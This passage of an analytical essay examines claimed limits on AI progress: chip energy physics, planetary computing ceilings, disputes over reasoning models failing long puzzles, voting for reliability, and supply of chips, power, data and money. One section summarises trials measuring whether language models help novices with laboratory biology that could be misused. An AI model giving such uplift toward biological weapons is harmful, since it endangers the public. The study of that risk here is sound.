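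Dettmers's best argument is about moving data. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic, but the numbers still have to travel from memory, and larger memories are slower because parts of them are further away. This physical limit assumes that memory and arithmetic are in separate places. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy for fetching a number from a separate memory chip at roughly a thousand times that of an operation on it. The CMOS ceiling mostly leaves out this energy, because Ho and colleagues counted mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit.

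Rubin can fetch about 20 terabytes a second from its memory, or 40 trillion 4-bit numbers. Its arithmetic units stay busy only if each number is used in nearly 900 operations. A language model writing a reply for one user needs only about two operations per number, a multiplication and an addition, for each word or part of a word. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 per cent of the time, waiting for data. Companies avoid this by using each number they fetch for many users at once.

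Dettmers also wrote that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". This is an economic claim and, judging by price data, it is wrong. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. NVIDIA's GB300, from 2025, gives about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as its A100, from 2020. These figures use peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, but switching to shorter numbers does not in itself raise them, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes.

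Dettmers's explanation is better than his claim. He thinks recent gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as shorter numbers. At 16-bit precision, Rubin performs only about 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100, which came out four years earlier. At 4 bits, it performs nearly nine times as many as at 16. Designers can't keep shortening numbers for long, since two more halvings would leave a single bit. How few bits a neural network can work with depends on the algorithms it uses. Dettmers argues that chips already use the best formats, but he bases this on experiments with current methods.

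His boldest forecast was that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained before further improvements became "physically infeasible". Dettmers gives an economic argument for this: steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, and better GPUs used to cancel out this growth but no longer do. If so, each improvement costs more than the last, and at some point nobody will pay for it. But he names no law of physics that rules out further improvement, and the date depends on budgets and on the supply of chips and power. His two years run until the end of 2027. Meanwhile NVIDIA reports that, on one model, a rack of Rubin chips produces up to ten times as much text per megawatt as a rack of GB200s, its leading product in early 2025.

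Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's reply, which is mostly about algorithms. Large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and the figure is often below 10 per cent when models answer users. Perfect use would therefore speed up training fivefold, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could double that to tenfold, which is roughly the gain Fu expects. In an extreme example from SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization*, programmers raised the output of an AMD chip running a new model 110-fold in 26 days. They started from a very slow first version, so few programs could be sped up that much.

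Engineers can't recover all of this headroom, because some of the arithmetic units are idle while they wait for data, as Dettmers says. Software can reuse data more cleverly, but it can't make the memory faster. A fivefold gain equals only about four years of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year. Fu also points out that today's models come from older chips and that the newest clusters have yet to show their effect. That point is economic, because it concerns the pace of building.

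Dettmers calls the transformer, the network design behind most language models, "close to physically optimal," but this too is a claim about algorithms. He offers no proof that every other design must do worse, and his claim has a shorter record of failed attempts behind it than the 3SUM conjecture had. A month later, on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the two agreed that AI agents were already worth using.

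### How much computing the Earth allows

Given a fixed energy supply, a limit on energy per operation also limits total computing. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by two of the three people who made the CMOS estimate, estimates that physical law permits about 10⁴⁰ operations a year on Earth. The paper borrows an estimate that matching one human brain takes about 10²³ operations a year, so the total would be enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, around ten million times the world's population.

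Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. If they had all been full of Rubin chips running at top speed, they would have performed about 2.4 × 10³¹ operations. This figure greatly overstates the real total, but it is still 400 million times smaller than the physical limit.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a stricter limit of 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. It assumes that chips reach the CMOS ceiling and can use 1 per cent of the energy the Earth radiates into space. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. By the standard formula for radiation, an extra 1 per cent would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, so the limit is partly a judgement about how much warming people would accept.

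Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether such limits could block explosive growth this century, which they define as world output growing by 30 per cent a year. They thought this very unlikely because the limits, though real, are too far away. *The Singularity May Be Near* makes a similar reply to Walsh about limits on intelligence. But exponential growth approaches even distant limits quickly. Computing that grows by 30 per cent a year would take about 75 years to grow 400-million-fold, and computing that doubles every year would take about 29.

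Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, reach the opposite conclusion from similar physics. They argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially at its present pace, the main bottleneck in the coming decades will be the laws of thermodynamics and the heat the Earth can absorb. This conclusion depends heavily on that growth continuing. To reach even the limit in *GATE*, computers would need about a hundred times the energy that humanity now uses for everything, and builders would probably run short of power stations and chip factories first. Even if they didn't, the limit wouldn't prevent computing from growing many million-fold before reaching it.

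*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers the extreme case where waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, and argues that efficiency cannot bypass this limit. Efficiency does not raise the limit on heat, but it does determine how much computing people get for each joule. Solar power also adds much less heat than nuclear fusion or fission would, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

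### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, so any argument that human-level thinking must take a power station is wrong.

It's harder to compare a chip's efficiency with a brain's, because nobody knows how many operations a brain's work is equivalent to. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, is 10²³ operations a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ a second. On that estimate, Rubin does about eleven times as many operations as a brain for 90 times the power, so the brain is about eight times as efficient. The CMOS ceiling would be about 30 times the brain's efficiency.

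Comparing energy per word gives a different answer. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. *More than MACs* (2025) found that language models on ordinary AI chips use less. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls the brain orders of magnitude more efficient, but it is referring to the energy used to train large models. Neither comparison settles which is more efficient, because a speaker's brain is also seeing, hearing and controlling a body, and a company trains a model once for all its users.

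The brain doesn't prove that transistors can do the same work on 20 watts. Its memory and processing are in the same place, which avoids much of the data movement that slows down a GPU, and its cells work in ways that chips don't copy. The brain's existence also doesn't show engineers which calculations to run. Newcomb argued similarly that birds prove only that something of a bird's weight can fly.

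The brain is not an upper limit either. Dettmers argues that a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to support a larger brain as well as her own, which makes human intelligence "a physical boundary that we cannot cross". Even if he is right about pregnancy, the boundary applies only to animals that grow inside their mothers. LeConte made the same mistake when he took the weight of the heaviest flying bird as the limit for flying machines. In both cases, a designer can make up for poor efficiency with more power. For example, a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains.

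## Controlled tests: language models on long puzzles and novices in laboratories

Physics leaves computers plenty of room to improve, but a calculation about energy can't tell anyone what a particular AI system is able to do. Researchers find that out by testing it. A failed test shows that one system failed under one set of conditions. To conclude that no such system could succeed, they also need a theory that explains the failure and covers the other systems. If someone trains a perceptron on exclusive-or for a year and it never learns, that is a fact about one perceptron. The contradiction between the four conditions on its weights is what rules out all the others. (The theorems about hallucination likewise cover every model on a list, whether or not anyone has tested it.)

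A successful test proves more than a failed one, because a single system that does the supposedly impossible thing shows that it is possible. This difference matters in recent disputes over whether language models can work through long puzzles and over whether they can help novices with laboratory work that someone might misuse.

### Four puzzles and a collapse in accuracy

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. It used four puzzles whose size can be increased one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker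 Jumping, the player swaps two rows of counters, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The main tests compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without first writing out long reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. A simulator checked every move.

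The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Past a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

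They concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". That sounds like an in-principle limit, but they offered no theory to explain the collapse or show that other systems must also collapse. They also acknowledged that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and blamed the design of the tests. The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The simulator still scored every model as having failed these versions, so the results counted a logical limit of the puzzle as a limit of the models.

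Lawsen also pointed out that each move in a written solution takes about ten tokens. The solution for 12 disks therefore takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the cap of 64,000. The solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000, so no model could have passed at 13 disks or more by writing out every move.

The token cap can't explain most of the collapse, because accuracy fell to nearly zero at about eight or nine disks, where the full list needs at most about 5,000 tokens. (An early draft of the reply had the cap taking effect at six or seven disks, because it mistakenly assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers objected.) Lawsen's remaining explanation is that models cut long answers short before they have to. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

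When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct, though the budget allowed only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are well known and probably in the models' training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They are right, but anyone who needs the puzzle solved can still run the program, so we can infer little from the collapse about what a model can do with a computer.

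In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their strongest remaining evidence is how early the models went wrong. The first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten disks, when the models had used only a small part of their available tokens. Several models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made valid moves only up to about the fourth.

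Early mistakes rule out the token cap as the main cause, but they can be explained without a special barrier. A model that gets 1 move in 100 wrong, whatever the size of the puzzle, would finish five disks 73 per cent of the time, eight disks 8 per cent of the time, and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a steady error rate makes success drop sharply as disks are added.

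A steady error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. It got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Errors at that rate would also spoil an 11-move puzzle only about one time in ten, too rarely to explain the failures at River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing with more than two pairs is rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. If so, the failures came from a shortage of examples, which developers can remedy.

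*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the tests with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found some support for each side. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the experimenters divided the task into stages. But when they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it solved some with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size are easier than they sound, because they need a boat for at least four people, which lets one pair ferry all the others across, one pair at a time. Shojaee and colleagues had dropped the large puzzles partly because a bigger boat changes the problem so much.

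### A million moves by vote

Five months after the Apple paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed a much weaker model solving a much larger Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle had 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and the model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

Each request to the model was for a single move. It contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system sent the same request several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded replies that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. The new position then went into the next request. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

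So the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found occurs in models that write out the whole solution in one go, not in language models in general. Shojaee and colleagues had also supplied a strategy in the prompt, so the difference comes from the splitting and the voting.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from finding one, and they tested only the first. They also knew in advance what counts as a step. An ordinary program can solve the same puzzle in about a second, so nobody needs a language model for it. The experiment matters because people often argue that small errors accumulate and prevent language models from doing long tasks at all.

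The arithmetic behind that argument is simple. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now let the system try each step three times and take the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two of the three tries do. With an error rate of e = 0.001, the chance of that is

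3e² − 2e³ ≈ 0.000003

and the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps rises to about 99.7 per cent. Tripling the work removes nearly all of the failures.

The rule that Meyerson and colleagues used is more efficient, because it asks for extra votes only when the answers disagree. If the right answer has a single rival and must get k votes ahead of it, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

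With p at 0.999 and a lead of two votes, the system would choose wrongly about once in a million steps, so it would finish the 20-disk puzzle only about a third of the time. A lead of three cuts the error rate to one in a billion, and the system would finish 99.9 per cent of the time. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. As with the threshold theorem for quantum computers, errors add overhead rather than making long tasks impossible, provided the error rate starts low enough. The condition here is lenient, since the right answer only has to be more common than any particular wrong one.

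### Where independence fails

Both calculations assume that errors are independent. When the pessimistic one is wrong, it is often because the system can notice and repair mistakes. A programmer who makes one slip in every hundred lines can still finish a 10,000-line program by testing it. Lawsen makes this objection to the formula pⁿ, which treats every slip as final.

The optimistic calculation fails when a model makes some of the same mistakes on every try. Suppose again that it gets 1 step in 1,000 wrong, but that a tenth of its errors are on steps it gets wrong every time. Voting removes only the other errors, so the chance of finishing 1,000 steps is about 90 per cent instead of 99.7, and more votes will not raise it. The chance of finishing a million steps is practically zero.

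Meyerson and colleagues checked whether two tries at the same step failed together more often than chance predicts. At their error rate, independent tries should both fail on only one or two steps in the whole puzzle. Double failures were much more common when they kept long and badly formatted replies, and discarding those replies reduced the number. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. They succeeded because the task had few such steps and they could detect confused answers, and the voting formula guarantees neither condition.

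*LEAD* (2026), which tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, describes a drawback of one-step requests. Isolating each move stops earlier text from confusing the model, but it also creates what the title calls a "no-recovery bottleneck". A request that contains only the current position gives the model no way to tell that an earlier move was a mistake, so once the vote picks a wrong move, later steps build on it. Long tasks outside puzzles usually have some steps that are much harder than the rest, and shared mistakes are likely on those steps.

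### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Researchers can measure how far the mistakes of today's best models are independent or repeated. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, giving sixteen correct answers in a row.

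The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right, but they averaged 86 per cent when all sixteen attempts at a question had to be right. The last column of this table shows what each model would score on this stricter test if its errors fell at random across all the questions.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four attempts at a question | All sixteen attempts in a family | All sixteen, if errors were random |
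|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% | 1% |

Every model did far better on the stricter test than it would have if its errors were random, because its errors cluster on certain questions. This clustering makes a model more reliable on the other questions but makes voting across attempts less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra gains almost nothing from four attempts instead of one, since it gets the same few questions wrong nearly every time. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts. The other half came from questions that it sometimes got right, and voting can help only with these.

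Using several different models doesn't always help either. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once. The models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three variants only 11 times in total.

These results don't show that the models lack some basic ability. A model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the family, and in most of the families that the best models failed, only one question gave them trouble. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, often a miscount or a misjudged position. Giving the models more time to reason helped a lot with arithmetic and rules but little with pictures. At its higher setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter test rose from 55 to 97.5 per cent for mathematical questions but only from 67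 to 70 per cent for visual ones.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the models look worse than they would on easy questions in general. The human testers, who each answered one variant from a family, got 90.8 per cent right, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that more than one of the four testers missed. Some of the models' failures were refusals to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 4.4 points higher on the stricter test if it had never refused.

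The reliability of these models is also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4 per cent on the stricter test, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent. Claude Fable rose from 49.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 73.7 per cent in version 5.2. One would expect such gains if the limit were specific to particular models, and Kelly and colleagues give no theoretical reason why the improvement must stop.

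Which of the scores matters in an argument about risk depends on the consequences of a failure. A hospital or power grid that relies on a model needs it to be right every time, but someone who can retry and discard failures needs it to be right only once. Poor reliability is therefore a reason not to put a model in charge of something important, but it offers little protection against misuse by someone who can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, which novices often can't do.

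### Hands-on skill as a barrier to misuse

Many biologists doubt that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons, because following the instructions takes skills that nobody can learn from a page. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* says that experts call these skills *tacit knowledge*, and that biologists learn them the way plumbers and surgeons do, by failing repeatedly beside someone more experienced. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

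This is a claim about a logistical bottleneck, since practice and teaching remove it. A stronger claim would be that words can never convey such skills, so no chatbot could help, however good it became. That would be much closer to an in-principle limit. But a chatbot can also look at photographs, answer questions and suggest what to try next, which covers part of what a teacher does. Experiments are needed to find out how much this helps.

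The early experiments were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares studies of whether AI gives people extra ability, or *uplift*. A 2024 study of 15 teams found no significant difference between those with AI and the internet and those with the internet alone. A trial by Anthropic with 30 experts found none either. A laboratory study with eight participants found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten had results that favoured the AI group but was too small to be conclusive. In a separate controlled trial, the measured uplift varied by model, from 1.70-fold with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4.

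### The 2025 laboratory trial

The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks meant to represent skills that someone could misuse. The judges didn't know who had used AI. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the companies' safety filters were off.

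The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

With only nine successes, the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

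After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 stages within the tasks, and at 21 of them, more of the AI group than of the control group reached that stage. These results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for the average participant. Because they chose the model after seeing that few people had finished, its estimate deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

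The trial gives some support to the idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what a pair of hands should do. But one task that specialists had expected to be hard for this very reason turned out to be fairly easy. More than half of the internet group managed it (55.3 per cent), as did 68.8 per cent of the AI group. And five people with nothing but the internet completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, so the skill barrier holds back most novices but not all. (They had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into a single project, which would have stopped some of them.)

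Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, reports that the result surprised many experts, who had expected AI to help more. In a survey before the results, specialists and expert forecasters overestimated both groups, predicting that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

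One reason for their optimism may be that language models help novices much more on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, which belong to the same generation as the models that gave little or no detectable advantage in the laboratory trial.

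### Wrong advice and the age of a null result

That contrast would be strong evidence for tacit knowledge if the models had supplied the right information and the novices couldn't carry it out, but the models had often given wrong advice. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, two organisations that study such risks, found this in November 2026 when they checked the participants' conversations and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

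The reanalysis focused on one task, which begins with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having passed the planning step, and only 12 went on to complete the task. On those figures, about four in five of the people with a good plan failed in the laboratory. But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, just 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people who passed the planning step was 41 per cent, roughly double the original 21 per cent.

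Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful than the rest, which would make 41 per cent too high for the group as a whole. Still, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and are better at answering badly written questions.

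Hands-on skill is still part of the explanation, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. More practice would presumably have helped some of them, and so might a model that could see what they were doing. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Hong and colleagues also found that, on the task they examined, people who used the models more were no more successful, which suggests that getting good help from a model is itself a skill.

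The trial's result applies to novices with four hours of training in using AI, working with the models of mid-2025. The available models changed even during the trial, with GPT-5 added on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Active Site calls the study a "snapshot", and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. A government that cites it in late 2026 to show that novices can't get dangerous help from AI is relying on results from models that several newer generations have replaced. We can infer little about those newer models from the trial unless we know what held the novices back and whether that has since improved.

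## Supply data and growth models: chips, power, money and AI research

Developers replaced the models used in the laboratory trial within months. How long they can keep improving AI at that pace depends partly on how many chips and how much electricity and money they can get. These limits are mostly economic, so sales figures, construction times and loan agreements can show which one is holding developers back now and how fast it is changing, but they can't show that it is permanent.

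### Chips

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its next-generation Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

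According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging held back chip production in 2025. Advanced packaging is the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Both constraints are logistical bottlenecks, since manufacturers know how to do the work but need more factories.

The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. This can't go on for long, because a company that owned a tenth of the stock and quadrupled its computing power every year while the stock grew 2.6-fold would own all of it in a little over five years.

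The shortage also affects some countries more than others, as the uranium-235 shortage did. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, where American export controls restrict the supply of the best chips.

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI had asked, in "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. These were their central estimates:

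| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 10³¹ |

They thought power was the tightest constraint, and that it would probably still allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The ranges around these figures were wide, some spanning a factor of a hundred or more.

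Training runs have grown roughly as the forecast requires. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would take a further 400-fold increase. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate developers would get there in late 2029. If training runs grew only as fast as chip sales do now, developers would get there a little over two years later, in early 2032.

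Growth in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for its successes, may slow down sooner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling it up at their current rate for only another year or two. Companies could increase it very quickly because it started as a small part of training, but once it takes up most of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total.

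### Power

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual outlook, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly twice what they used in 2025 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple.

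The central projection in IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) stays close to the one from 2025, although spending has risen sharply and five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. The report attributes this to bottlenecks, which include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, with timelines of up to about six years.

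These projections are hard to reconcile with the growth in chips. Tripling in five years means growing by about 25 per cent a year. If chips also become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, as Epoch AI found in 2024, this electricity can run about 1.75 times as much computing each year as the year before. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year it measured. If that growth continued until 2030, AI data centres would need about 22 times as much electricity as in 2025. So either computing will grow more slowly, or chips will improve faster than they have, or the IEA's projection is too low.

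A slowdown seems the most likely of these, because a company that can't plug in its chips will eventually stop ordering them. But even at 1.75-fold growth a year, the world's AI computing would grow about 16-fold in five years. The delay may also be temporary. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says the bottlenecks make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in removing these bottlenecks could push demand higher after 2030.

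### Training data

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in "Will We Run Out of Data?" that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032 and estimated that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text.

The forecast changed mainly because two premises had turned out to be wrong. Developers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful for training as books and articles, and that they could train a model on the same text about four times with little loss compared with new text. The stock of human writing is still finite and grows slowly, so the constraint is real, but how much training a developer can get from it depends on the method.

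The original date has now passed and models are still improving. Developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which doesn't use up human text in the same way. This works well for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but it's harder for tasks such as laboratory biology, where checking an answer may take weeks of work.

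### Money

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided or committed. About $35 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, and $15 billion is for five data centres to house such systems.

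Most of this debt has a guarantor. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover much of the loss on the first loan if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support to the data centres. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, but they charged 8.5 per cent interest instead of 5.75, partly because they lacked the guarantee and partly because they get repaid later. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term.

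Executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda took the opposite view on a panel reported by The Information, saying that capital is replacing computing power as the main bottleneck. Their companies rent out AI computing and need a lot of capital to build it. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and under one projection of demand the total cost by 2030 could approach $7 trillion. Even the largest companies are nearing the limit of what they can fund themselves. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the combined capital spending of five of them was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

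Both views can be right, since a company backed by Google can borrow on terms that a smaller one can't. The Anthropic loans show that lenders were willing in 2026, but lenders can change their minds much faster than anyone can build a turbine factory. The guarantors profit from the same boom as the borrowers, so a sharp fall in AI revenue might get both into trouble at once.

Customers may want more AI than this investment can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that companies process is growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because only the companies know how large the models processing those tokens are. If a shortage comes, Epoch AI expects the price of the best models to rise and everyday users to switch to smaller ones, which are also improving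 quickly. A government that relied on such a shortage for safety would be relying on higher prices, which keep AI from the customers least willing to pay.

Epoch AI has remained fairly optimistic about supply. In a later study for Google DeepMind, it again examined the bottlenecks to scaling until 2030 and concluded that each could probably be overcome.

### Whether scaling is enough

More chips and power will not produce human-level AI if the methods that use them cannot reach it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics.

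The question didn't ask when advanced AI would arrive, although people often cite the result as evidence that it is far away. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect somebody to find the missing method next year. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the report came out, and some respondents may have counted them as a new approach while others didn't. The survey is decent evidence that many experts expected new ideas to be needed as well as scaling. No respondent had proved this, so it is at most an algorithmic limit on present methods, of the kind that Minsky and Papert suspected for many-layered networks.

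### Amdahl's law

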